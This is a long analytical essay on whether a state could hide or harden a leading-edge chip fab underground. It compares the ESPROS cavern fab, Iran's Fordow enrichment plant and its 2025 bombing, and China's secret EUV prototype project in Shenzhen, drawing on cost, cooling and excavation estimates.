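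Particle filters do not stop gases, and traces of some gases can ruin a wafer. A few parts per billion of ammonia can neutralise the acid that DUV photoresist needs to form a pattern. Acid vapours corrode metal lines, and organic vapours leave a film on lenses. Fabs therefore also use chemical filters, often with activated carbon. Building underground adds fumes from blasting and diesel engines, and ammonia from fresh concrete. A builder making chips in one cavern while digging the next would have to keep the two caverns' air supplies separate.

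### A still floor

Engineers usually state vibration limits as speeds. On the scale many fabs use, the two common limits for demanding equipment are about 6 and 3 micrometres a second. People begin to feel vibration at around 100 micrometres a second. At ten vibrations a second, the higher limit allows the floor to move by about 0.1 micrometres. That is several times the width of the finest features on a modern chip, so lithography machines have their own isolation systems.

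Rock helps most with vibration, because a hard, heavy floor far from roads moves very little. But a builder can get much of the benefit without a cavern. EPFL, the technology institute in Lausanne, describes surface fabs that stand on deep piles anchored in bedrock. IBM built laboratories for extremely sensitive experiments beside a motorway and above a railway tunnel. Chemistry World's *New labs, shielded against all sources of background noise, host experiments* reports that IBM put the foundations directly on bedrock after three years of planning and testing. Semiconductor Digest's *Building Vibration-free Environment* reports that the owner of a memory-chip fab at the foot of Mount Etna, an active volcano, commissioned extensive geological surveys before laying the foundations.

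A cavern also doesn't reduce vibration from the fab's own pumps, fans and pipes. The British company Mason UK worked on this problem at an Irish site being upgraded to make 14 nm chips, according to Plant & Civil Engineer's *Vibration control fit for a new generation of chips*. Eureka's *When failure is not an option* lists 3,800 mounts, 1,600 hangers for pipes and ducts, and 400 flexible pipe connectors for what appears to be the same job. An underground fab would need similar equipment, and might need more if its heavy machinery stood on the same rock as the lithography machines.

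Amberg advertises complete shielding from radiation as another benefit of the cavern. Rock blocks radio waves well but hardly weakens slowly changing magnetic fields, such as those from an electric railway. These fields can disturb the electron microscopes that fabs use for inspection.

### Temperature, humidity and heat

Clean rooms need a steady temperature because materials expand as they warm. *Clean room facility* describes a research clean room at SRON, the Dutch space research institute, that runs at 19 to 21°C, controlled to within half a degree, with humidity between 35% and 60%. The lithography area of a modern fab is usually held to within about a tenth of a degree. Silicon expands by 2.6 parts per million per degree, so a change of a tenth of a degree stretches a 300 mm wafer by almost 80 nm. Successive layers on an advanced chip have to line up to within a few nanometres. Lithography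 machines can correct for even expansion, but they work best when the expansion is small.

Humidity matters because dry air lets static electricity build up, while damp air corrodes metal and changes how photoresist behaves. Air inside a mountain tends to be damp. Warming saturated air from 14°C to 21°C lowers its relative humidity to about 64%, which is still above SRON's limit. The fab would have to dry its air, but the starting conditions would be about the same in January and July.

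The mountain's constant 14°C may save a plant as small as ESPROS a useful amount of air conditioning, but it can't cool a large fab. Nearly all the electricity a fab uses turns into heat, and rock conducts heat slowly. If the main cavern at Sargans were kept at 21°C throughout, the nearby rock would warm up, and after a year the walls, floor and roof would be absorbing perhaps 10 to 20 kilowatts, about the output of a boiler for one house. One of TSMC's Arizona fabs needs 119 megawatts on average. Even if TSMC spread that fab's clean room through several kilometres of caverns like the one at Sargans, the rock would absorb less than 1% of the heat.

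The rest has to leave through pipes or ducts. Surface fabs generally use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Removing 119 megawatts this way takes about 4.2 million litres of water a day, almost exactly the difference between the water each Arizona fab should take in and the wastewater it should send out. The towers need open air, so they would have to stand outside the mountain.

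A river could replace the towers, but the fab would have to take 2.8 m³ of water a second and return it 10°C warmer. Cooling with air alone would be far harder. For the same 10°C rise, the fab would have to blow out almost 10,000 m³ of air a second, and at 10 metres a second the exhaust tunnel would need three times the cross-section of the ESPROS cavern. All three methods would produce a warm outlet that a thermal camera could detect, though the camera could not distinguish a fab from another large heat source, such as a data centre.

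### Poisonous gases and ways out

Fabs use some dangerous gases. Arsine can kill at a few parts per million, and silane can catch fire on contact with air. Surface fabs keep the cylinders in ventilated cabinets or separate buildings, run the gases through double-walled pipes and place detectors throughout the plant. They also treat the exhaust before releasing it through roof stacks.

An underground fab would need all of these precautions and would have less margin for error. Smoke and gas have fewer ways to escape from a cavern, and arsine is heavier than air, so it would collect on the lower floors where the pumps are. The ventilation would have to keep working during a fire or a power cut. The exhaust would also need long shafts to the surface, and enough fresh air would have to come in to replace it. Swissmem's photographs show a ventilation shaft at the foot of the Gonzen, and the ESPROS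 plant there is tiny compared with a leading-edge fab.

The rules on emergency escape may be the hardest to meet. The International Building Code, the basis for most American building rules, requires workers in a fab with sprinklers to be within 200 feet (61 m) of an exit. It also requires the occupied floors of a fabrication area to be at or above ground level. A cavern with a level entrance from a hillside might satisfy the ground-level rule, but a hall at the bottom of a shaft would not.

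The main cavern at Sargans is short enough to meet the distance limit if it has an exit at each end. Amberg still lists escape routes and ventilation among the things that needed detailed planning. A leading-edge fab would have hundreds of people on each shift. A government that built a fab in secret could ignore the code, but a serious fire could then kill engineers it would struggle to replace.

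### From one cavern to a full-size fab

Intel's Fab 11X has about 37,000 m² of clean room, 14 times the reported figure for ESPROS. In 2022, TSMC reported 58,000 m² for each phase of Fab 18, the model for its Arizona fabs.

The main ESPROS cavern has a volume of 32,400 m³, or 12 m³ for each square metre of clean room. At that ratio, Fab 11X would need about 450,000 m³ of excavation. This estimate is probably too low, because some of the ESPROS clean room may lie outside the main cavern and a full fab needs far more space for services.

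Above-ground plants give a better idea of how much more. Intel's Fab 32 has about 17,000 m² of clean room in a 93,000 m² plant, according to *Slowing Moore’s Law*. *Delivering complex fabs with speed and precision*, by the engineering company Exyte, describes a European project with a 22,000 m² clean room, 78,000 m² of fab space and a 40,000 m² utilities building. Both have about 5.4 m² of total floor for each square metre of clean room. Assuming each storey is 5 m high, that is about 27 m³ of space per square metre of clean room.

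| Plant | Clean room | Rock at the ESPROS ratio | Rock with all services underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte's European project | 22,000 m² | 260,000 m³ | 590,000 m³ |
| Intel Fab 11X | 37,000 m² | 450,000 m³ | 1 million m³ |
| TSMC Fab 18, one phase | 58,000 m² | 700,000 m³ | 1.6 million m³ |

A builder could leave the offices, cooling towers and some utilities on the surface, so the last column is closer to an upper limit.

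These amounts of rock are large but not extraordinary. Intel's contractors moved about 670,000 m³ of earth for Fab 42, which stands above ground. Digging the Gotthard Base Tunnel, a railway tunnel under the Swiss Alps, produced about 28 million tonnes of rock, roughly ten times as much as a hole of a million cubic metres would. A country that builds mountain railways or underground power stations already has the workers and machines for the job.

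It would be difficult to do unnoticed, though. A million cubic metres of rock weighs about 2.7 million tonnes. At 25 tonnes a load, removing it in two years would take more than 200 lorry loads every working day. ESPROS sold its rock openly, which is the easiest way to get rid of it, but the buyers know about the rock and the invoices record the sales.

The shape of the space is a bigger engineering problem than its volume. Fabs on the surface have wide, open clean rooms so that overhead vehicles can carry wafers between machines by short routes. In caverns 18 m wide, the clean room of Fab 11X would be just over 2 km long. Good rock allows wider spans, such as the ice-hockey arena dug into a hill at Gjøvik, Norway, for the 1994 Winter Olympics, which is 61 m wide and 91 m long. At that width, the clean room would still be 600 m long, nearly seven times the length of the arena. It would more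 likely be built as parallel halls separated by thick walls of rock, with connecting tunnels for the wafers. Each wafer would pass through those tunnels many times during its months in the fab. Under the American distance limit, 2 km of narrow halls would also need an exit about every 120 m.

Height is less of a problem. Intel's typical fab, at 21 m, is only a little taller than the ESPROS cavern. Chillers and electrical equipment could go into side caverns. Vacuum pumps are harder to move because they work best close to the machines they serve. The access tunnel must also be large enough for the machines, some of which arrive in very big crates. If a hall is too small for the next generation of equipment, enlarging it means blasting beside a working clean room.

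### What going underground adds to the price

Marchesi told Hewett that there was no cheaper way to build and run the ESPROS fab. Marchesi is the company's head of marketing, so the claim needs checking, and the cost of a clean room on the surface allows a rough comparison. The German company Jenoptik spent just under €100 million on a fab for optical parts and sensors with 11,000 m² of floor, including 2,000 m² of clean room, according to I-Connect007. That is about €50,000 per square metre of clean room, excluding production equipment. The ESPROS budget was about CHF 44,000 per square metre, or €27,000 at the 2007 exchange rate. German building prices have nearly doubled since then, so the two costs are close after adjusting for that increase.

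The figures for a planned Swiss chip laboratory are similar. Swissinfo's *Chip-making factory aims to boost Swiss semiconductors* reports a 4,000 m² clean room for an initial CHF 100 million, rising to CHF 300 million with the full range of services. That is CHF 25,000 to CHF 75,000 per square metre.

These comparisons are rough because the ESPROS figure is a budget, it may include some equipment, and the company may not have fitted out all the space. A trade directory entry, *ESPROS Photonics AG*, lists about 8,400 m² of facilities in total, and some of that space is in ordinary buildings. Even so, nothing here suggests that building inside the mountain made the plant several times more expensive.

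Published cost estimates for underground construction in general vary a lot. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2002 paper by Linger and colleagues, which gives the usual estimate as three to five times the cost of building on the surface. They disagree with it and, based on Norwegian experience with underground power stations and waste treatment plants, suggest a multiplier of only 1.25, with possible savings in the long run. A US Army overview reached a similar conclusion. However, power stations and treatment plants are simpler inside than fabs, and Norway has unusually good rock and a lot of practice building underground.

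Branwen applies the range of 25% to more than 500% to the price of the whole fab. For ordinary underground construction, it should apply only to the building, because a lithography machine costs the same underground as above ground. The building's share of the total is known fairly well from Texas and from VerWey's research.

| Building's share of the fab's cost | Building costs 1.25 times as much | 3 times | 5 times |
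|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (VerWey's low estimate) | total rises 5% | 40% | 80% |
| 35% (Samsung, Texas) | 9% | 71% | 141% |
| 38% (TSMC, Texas) | 10% | 76% | 152% |

For TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan, the extra cost would be about $2 billion with the Norwegian multiplier, $17 billion with a multiplier of three and $34 billion with a multiplier of five. These estimates could be too high, because the building budget covers offices and other structures that could stay on the surface. They could also be too low, because some of the building services counted as equipment would cost more inside a mountain.

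The price of digging suggests that the lower figures are more realistic. The Gotthard Base Tunnel cost about CHF 12 billion, or a little over CHF 1,100 per cubic metre of rock removed. That includes the tracks, power supply and safety systems, and much of the work took place under more than a kilometre of mountain. At the same rate, a million cubic metres of caverns for a fab would cost about CHF 1.1 billion, around 6% of the Texas budget. For the building to cost five times the normal amount, most of the extra $34 billion would have to go on something other than excavation. Ventilation, cooling pipes, exits and awkwardly shaped halls would be expensive, but they probably wouldn't add that much.

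## Iran's Fordow plant and the case for a hardened fab

Iran's Fordow uranium enrichment plant, built under a mountain near the city of Qom, is the best-known modern attempt to hide a strategic factory and protect it with rock. Unlike ESPROS, Iran had to plan for discovery and attack. Foreign intelligence services identified the plant before Iran could finish it, and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

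Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to 3–5% for most power reactors or about 90% for weapons. A centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Each machine separates very little, so engineers connect many of them in groups called cascades. Iran's cascades had 164 or 174 machines each.

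### How Iran built Fordow and who noticed

Iran said it began the plant in the second half of 2007, in a shelter it had already prepared in case of air attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) that commercial satellite images showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Documents that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018 also point to an early start. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) traces the plant to a secret weapons programme. The plans show a hall 250 m long and 13 m wide, with traps at the tunnel entrances to catch blast and debris from bombs. The plant would have made about 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Some of this comes from briefings by Israeli officials, who had an interest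 in the conclusion, but the tunnel plans match the entrances visible from above.

According to *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, a set of American talking points from 2009, the tunnels were on a Revolutionary Guard base, and only the most senior people in Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about the plant.

The digging was harder to hide. Iran's first secret enrichment plant, at Natanz, became public in 2002, and American agencies expected another. Fox News reported that spy satellites detected excavation near Qom, but for years nobody could agree on its purpose. According to Albright and colleagues, Britain, France, Israel and the United States called it an "enigma site". In late 2007 one of the four saw work there that seemed more likely to be nuclear, and another then added information that probably came from human sources. By early 2009 all four were confident of the site's purpose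 because they had learned that Iran was installing pipes and instruments for centrifuges.

The American, French and British governments still waited to announce Fordow. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official explained that a site like this "could have multiple uses" at an early stage. Iran learned that others knew about the plant, and on 21 September 2009 it sent the IAEA a short letter about a new plant. The American, French and British leaders revealed Fordow publicly four days later. In October, inspectors found that it had room for 16 cascades, or about 3,000 centrifuges, but did not contain any yet.

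About seven years passed between the first construction at Fordow and a confident identification. A fab takes three to five years to build, so with the same delay, one could be running before anyone was sure what it was. But those seven years include a period around 2004 and 2005 when work seems to have almost stopped. A fab would also be harder to hide than Fordow, which was small, because it would leave a much larger heap of rock and its builder would have to order machines from foreign companies.

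Inspectors alone would probably not have found Fordow. The IAEA relies on national intelligence agencies for tips about secret sites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. However, other states discovered the weapons programmes behind those plants, or the governments running them abandoned them, before any produced a weapon.

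Inspectors still had unanswered questions after they got inside. They found workers removing the pipes from one of Fordow's two halls, which Iran said was because it had forgotten to paint the ceiling. Several inspectors concluded from the size of the remaining equipment that Iran had meant the hall for weapon-grade uranium. A reported drawing from 2007 shows a civilian layout, but Albright and colleagues suspect that it was part of a cover story.

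### The strikes of June 2025

Fordow's halls lie about 300 feet (90 m) underground, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025). To reach them, the United States used the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound (13.6-tonne) bomb that burrows into the ground before it explodes. Lopez's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (2025) reports that the bomb's design and the plans for attacking Fordow went back about 15 years. The Pentagon's specialists in underground targets began studying the site in 2009, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site*.

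American bombers dropped 12 of these bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, PBS reported. At Fordow they aimed at the ventilation shafts, which Iran had capped with cement a few days earlier. According to Good Morning America (2025), all 12 bombs went down two shafts. The bombs did not have to break through 90 m of solid rock because the shafts already ran through it.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board soon afterwards that he expected very significant damage, partly because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. Within days he said the machines were no longer running, as Ynet's *IAEA chief* reported. Violent shaking would have been enough to stop them, regardless of how much of the hall collapsed. But a leaked American intelligence assessment estimated that the nuclear programme as a whole had been delayed by only a few months.

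Inspectors have not returned to Fordow, so everything known about its present state comes from outside the mountain. Iran says it will not let them into the damaged plants until the war that began in February 2026 has ended permanently. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September 2026 they visited only the Bushehr power station. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged plants. Iran may have held off because the damage is too great, or because it expects more bombs if it starts work.

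Iran may also still have a hidden plant. It declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the war started first. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there. The agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An enrichment plant is small enough for such uncertainty to last more than a year.

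### A centrifuge hall compared with a fab

| | Fordow | A leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| Main production area | 3,250 m² | 22,000 to 58,000 m² |
| Electricity | under 1 megawatt (rough estimate) | 119 megawatts |
| Water to remove the heat by evaporation | about 32,000 litres a day | 4.2 million litres a day |
| Main supplies | perhaps 10 tonnes of uranium compound a year | 18 to 26 million litres of water a day, plus gases and chemicals |
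| Machines | about 3,000, nearly all alike | about 1,200, of many kinds |
| Source of the machines | mostly Iranian workshops | mostly American, Dutch and Japanese companies |
| Yearly product | about 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium, as first planned | about 300,000 wafers |

The estimate of Fordow's electricity use allows a generous 300 watts for each centrifuge, including its share of the pumps and cooling. Even if the true figure is several times higher, a fab needs far more power. In 2009, inspectors saw a utilities building at Fordow with transformers and water chillers. A building like that can serve the whole plant, while a fab's cooling system would be a large industrial site of its own.

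The estimate for supplies is based on Natanz, which took in 10.4 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride in a little under a year, an amount one lorry could carry. Natanz had about 3,900 centrifuges in use at the end of that period. A fab's wafers weigh only about 38 tonnes a year, but processing them also requires a constant flow of water, nitrogen and chemicals.

Centrifuges can spin unattended for long periods, so a small crew can run a hall. A fab needs hundreds of people on each shift, including specialists in many different machines. They would all have to travel to the mountain or live in it.

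The biggest difference between Fordow and a hardened fab is the machines. Iran got its early centrifuge designs from Pakistan's nuclear smuggling network and needed a lot of foreign help, but it learned to make centrifuges by the thousand. A military factory made the rotating parts, which are the most sensitive. A state that can make one good centrifuge can fill a hall with copies, but to equip a fab it would have to learn to make, or import, every kind of machine used in the process.

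An enrichment plant is also useful long before it is complete. By early 2014 Iran had installed about 2,700 centrifuges at Fordow but was enriching uranium with only 696 of them, in four cascades. A fab could also run with a quarter of its machines, but only if they included at least one of every necessary kind. If the fab had no working lithography machine, its other thousand machines would be useless.

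A government also needs far less weapon-grade uranium than chips by weight. Thirty kilograms of the uranium can change a country's military position. The same weight of finished wafers is about 235 wafers, which the big American AI chip designers used roughly every five hours in 2025. A small enrichment plant can therefore matter, so enrichment is much better suited to a site inside a mountain than chipmaking is.

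### Shaking and power cuts

Grossi's reasoning about centrifuges applies partly to fabs. Quarry blasting can shake nearby houses at 10 millimetres a second without harming them, but that is 2,000 or 3,000 times the usual vibration limit for demanding chipmaking machines. A bomb that missed the clean room could therefore still stop production.

The shaking might not stop production for long, however. The vibration limit is for printing good chips, and the machines can survive vibration well above it. After a strong earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools working again within 10 hours. A running centrifuge is probably more fragile than most fab machines, because its rotor can tear itself apart. But Iran can make new centrifuges at home, while a fab under export controls might never get a replacement for a broken lithography machine.

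Even a brief power interruption can lose a fab weeks of production. In 2010 a 0.07-second voltage dip was more than the backup supply at the Toshiba–SanDisk memory fab could handle, and the fab lost a fifth of a quarter's output. That is about 18 days of production, but *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that the fab took only two days to return to full operation. If it was fully stopped for those two days, the other 16 days' worth must have been mostly wafers that the interruption spoiled on the line. In June 2019 a 13-minute outage at a fab run by Toshiba and Western Digital cut the world's flash memory output for that quarter by an estimated 16%.

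Both fabs lost weeks of work without being bombed, and building them under a mountain would not have helped. Rock protects the clean room, but the power lines, water mains and suppliers stay outside. An attacker who could not reach the clean room could hit a substation instead and ruin the wafers in progress. A fab the size of the one in Arizona, starting 25,000 wafers a month and taking three months to finish each one, has about 75,000 on the line at any time.

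The fab could have its own power station. Branwen puts the cost at $1 million to $7 million per megawatt, so 119 megawatts would cost at most about $830 million, or roughly 3% of the price of a $30 billion fab. This would protect the fab well against a grid fault or a small group of saboteurs, but an air force could bomb the power station too, unless it was also inside the mountain.

Fordow could fairly easily have stored enough diesel underground to run its own generators for a month. At 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, the fuel would take up about 160 m³, which would fit in a side tunnel. A fab would need more than 21,000 m³ for the same period, two-thirds of the volume of the main ESPROS cavern. Its generators would also need huge amounts of fresh air and would add heat and exhaust.

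Storing water would take even more space. At the rates planned for Arizona, a month's supply for one fab would fill at least 540,000 m³, almost as much as the caverns needed to house Exyte's European project with all its services underground. Recycling could greatly reduce this volume. The gas plants and chemical suppliers would still be outside, and some of the chemicals would degrade in storage.

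### How deep a fab would have to be

Branwen estimates that protection against nuclear or bunker-busting bombs would take up to 2,000 feet (610 m) of rock, nearly seven times the depth of Fordow. That may not add much to the price, because a builder can tunnel into the side of a tall mountain. On a 30-degree slope, a level tunnel about 1 km long would reach that depth. The main restriction is that the country must have a suitable mountain near water and a large power supply.

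Branwen's example of a properly hardened site is the Cheyenne Mountain complex, the Cold War air-defence command centre in Colorado. A 1997 web page estimated that duplicating it "with all of its missions" would cost about $18 billion, or roughly $37 billion in today's money. That is more than a 2 nm fab costs, and Branwen thinks a fab would need an even larger complex.

The $18 billion figure is a poor guide to the cost of hardening. Cheyenne Mountain's original construction cost $142 million in 1965, which Branwen converts to about $1 billion today, so most of the $18 billion was probably for computers, communications and other equipment that a fab would not need. The engineering doesn't transfer well either. The buildings inside the mountain stand on more than a thousand steel springs so that they can sway when a bomb shakes the rock, while lithography machines need a stiff, heavy floor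 that hardly moves. A hardened fab would have to meet both requirements, and nobody is known to have built one that does.

An underground fab's openings are a more serious weakness than its depth. Iran could cap Fordow's shafts before an attack because a centrifuge hall produces little heat. A fab could not close its cooling system and keep working. If 119 megawatts of heat went into a million cubic metres of cavern air, the air would warm by 1°C about every 10 seconds. The fab would have to shut down before each raid, so even a raid that did no damage would interrupt production.

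Entrances are also hard to protect. In March 2026, strikes at Natanz destroyed the two buildings where staff entered the underground halls and a third that covered the only vehicle ramp, according to Dnews' *Νέο χτύπημα ΗΠΑ-Ισραήλ στα πυρηνικά του Ιράν*. A fab could have more and stronger entrances, but it would still need at least one for supplies.

Iran responded to the bombing of Fordow by continuing to dig at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeper site in granite near Natanz. The work is visible in satellite images. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction in 2026 than in any earlier year. The analysts think that even the GBU-57 bomb might not destroy the site completely, according to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). They also see no sign that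 the plant is running.

Nobody had bombed the deeply buried nuclear site Iran was building by September 2026, but that is weak evidence of the rock's strength, because American forces had concentrated on other kinds of targets. The Pentagon has also paid to repair an underground test site in New Mexico, and Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) reports that sources linked the test planned there to Iran's deepest facilities. A fab would have to outlast several generations of bombs, and its owner could not easily move it deeper.

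### A hardened fab that everyone knows about

A government might still want a hardened fab in case of war, even if it didn't hide the plant. It could recruit workers and bring in machines openly, and sell chips in peacetime to help pay for the plant. The rock above the fab would only have to make an attack difficult enough that an enemy chose another target.

Fordow survived for almost 16 years after its exposure, and Western negotiators could not persuade Iran to close it in the 2015 nuclear deal. Israel attacked it in June 2025 but did not breach the underground halls. Only the United States had both the bomb and the aircraft to breach them, so hardening could work well against most countries. How much it helped before 2025 is less clear, because nobody bombed the more exposed plant at Natanz in those years either.

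The strike also weakens Branwen's argument that no state would bomb fabs to delay AI. Branwen drew on the early Cold War, when the United States chose not to attack the Soviet nuclear programme. In 2025 the United States attacked another country's factories to delay a technology it feared. Iran was much weaker than the Soviet Union, so the strike is weak evidence of what would happen to a fab in China, but a smaller country could not count on the same restraint.

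For a short war, a stockpile of chips made in advance by an ordinary fab would be a better investment than a hardened fab. An Arizona-sized fab's yearly output of 300,000 wafers would fit in about 600 m³ of standard wafer boxes, roughly a fiftieth of the ESPROS cavern's volume. The chips would slowly go out of date, and the state would need to store memory chips as well, but it would not have to keep a factory working under attack.

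A long war would give a hardened fab more of an advantage, if it could keep running. Its machines would still need parts and servicing, so the fab would suit a country that already made its own machines and materials. That country would also have to protect the factories that make them.

China tried to protect a whole industrial system this way in the 1960s, when Mao Zedong's "Third Front" programme put nuclear weapons laboratories and plants in the mountains of Sichuan to shield them from American or Soviet attack. The New York Times' *Deep in China's Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape* reports that tens of thousands of people worked there in secret. Many of the sites closed or shrank after tensions eased in the 1980s, and scientists often moved to a new laboratory in Mianyang. Others kept operating and have expanded since about 2019. One has a 360-foot ventilation stack, and analysts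 track the site's growth in commercial satellite images.

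## China's secret EUV project in Shenzhen

A leading-edge fab hidden in the mountains of Sichuan would still need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, or scanners. Only ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Most of a fab's other machines are available from more than one company, so scanners would probably be the hardest equipment for a government planning a secret leading-edge fab to get. Chinese chipmakers can get closer to the leading edge with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but they can't reach it.

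In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had secretly built a prototype EUV machine. The investigation, which Daily Sabah also published as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), is the best public evidence of how well a state can hide an advanced chipmaking project.

### How an EUV scanner works

An EUV scanner makes its light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a powerful laser as they fly through a chamber. Each droplet is about a third as wide as a human hair. A weak pulse flattens it, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. Daily Sabah gives the plasma's temperature as 200,000°C. The plasma emits the 13.5 nm light, which a curved mirror gathers and sends into the rest of the machine.

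Almost every material absorbs light of this wavelength, as Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute explain in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Because air and glass would both stop the light, it travels through a near-vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors where older scanners use lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects at most about 70% of the light.

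If each mirror reflects 70% of the light, less than 3% is left after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). At 65%, only 1.3% would be left. Slightly worse mirrors therefore roughly halve the light that reaches the wafer, which is one reason good optics are so hard to do without.

One of the reflections is off the mask, which in an EUV scanner is a mirror with the pattern on top in a light-absorbing material. More mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer as a narrow strip. The mask and the wafer sit on moving platforms called stages, which travel in step so that the strip sweeps across each chip. The stages have to move fast and stay aligned to within about a nanometre. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the company's newest standard model processes 230 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds, compared with 160 an hour for the previous model.

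An ASML EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, notes that it travels by cargo plane and that the customer needs extensive help installing and calibrating it. Fedasiuk and Torres put the price at $150 million to $400 million, depending on the model. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reports EUV sales of €11.6 billion for 2025, which works out at about €240 million a machine.

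A scanner draws roughly a megawatt of electricity, only about 1% of what one of TSMC's Arizona fabs needs, so nobody would find a single scanner by looking at power use.

### One supplier, and its suppliers

EUV machines are unusually easy to count for such an important product. ASML sold 48 in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. Four of the 48 were a newer type that prints finer patterns. By spring 2026 the company had made 340 in all, of which 314 were in use and 26 retired.

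ASML in turn depends on a few companies that nobody has managed to replace. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of its lenses, mirrors and other optical parts, according to an essay on longform.social based on ASML's annual report. Some of the mirrors take months to make. ASML spent more than 20 years developing its light source with Cymer, an American company it bought in 2013, and the German laser maker Trumpf, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*.

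Cymer's role gives Washington some legal power over Dutch machines, because American export rules can cover foreign products that use American technology. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and the Dutch government has banned exporting them to China since 2019.

ASML stays involved with a machine long after selling it. Servicing and upgrades for all its products earned it €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. Even the older DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's employees look after the EUV machines constantly. The machines also stay connected to the company. In a document it circulated in Washington in 2026, ASML said that it could detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

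A thief would therefore have to take apart a 180-tonne machine, fly it out, reassemble it and keep it running without the manufacturer's expertise. The Shenzhen project got around part of this problem by hiring the manufacturer's former employees.

### The laboratory in Shenzhen

Fanny Potkin of Reuters broke the story on 17 December 2025. Nenni reposted it on a chip industry forum under the title *Exclusive-How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. Most of what follows comes from two people who knew the project, and a third source supports some of it.

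A team of former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. After failing to match the size of the originals, they made the machine many times larger to get more power. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. By December it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. A fab with several machines this big would need a much larger clean room, which would be a particular problem inside a mountain.

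Reuters' sources thought the team could hardly have copied the machines without the former ASML engineers. Many of them were Chinese-born and had recently retired, so they had less to lose professionally. China's wider drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, which began in 2019, offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. One recruit was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with the bonus. Inside the laboratory, the engineer recognised former colleagues who were also using false names, and had instructions to call them by those names.

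The Shenzhen case supports Branwen's point about tacit knowledge, because the project needed people who had done the work before. But it also suggests a rich state can hire enough of them to start such a project.

The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. According to two sources, it also used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of this. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who succeeds gets a bonus.

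The government runs the project, and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. An optics institute in Changchun worked out how to bring the EUV light into the prototype's optical system. Huawei's chip teams work separately and do not know what the others are doing. Many team members sleep at work during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks have limited phone access.

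The details of the prototype come only from a few unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, and the Chinese government and Huawei did not respond to its questions. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, told international journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment. This gives the Reuters report some support, but it confirms only that a programme exists, and Yu gave no date for the equipment.

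### What stayed secret

The prototype stayed out of the news for less than a year, but the effort behind it began earlier. Two Chinese ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020, so the planning may have stayed secret for about five years.

Secrecy seems to have worked fairly well while it lasted. In April 2025, when the prototype was already complete, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may not have known about the prototype, or he may have considered it unimportant. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known more than they made public, as they did for years with Fordow.

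China did much less to hide the rest of the programme. Its leaders had said openly that they wanted self-sufficiency in chips, and official documents described the recruitment bonuses. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, joined a state optics institute in Shanghai, where Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website in March 2025. According to Asia Times, Chinese media reported that two teams were developing EUV light sources in parallel. Older ASML equipment was on sale at Chinese online auctions as late as October 2025.

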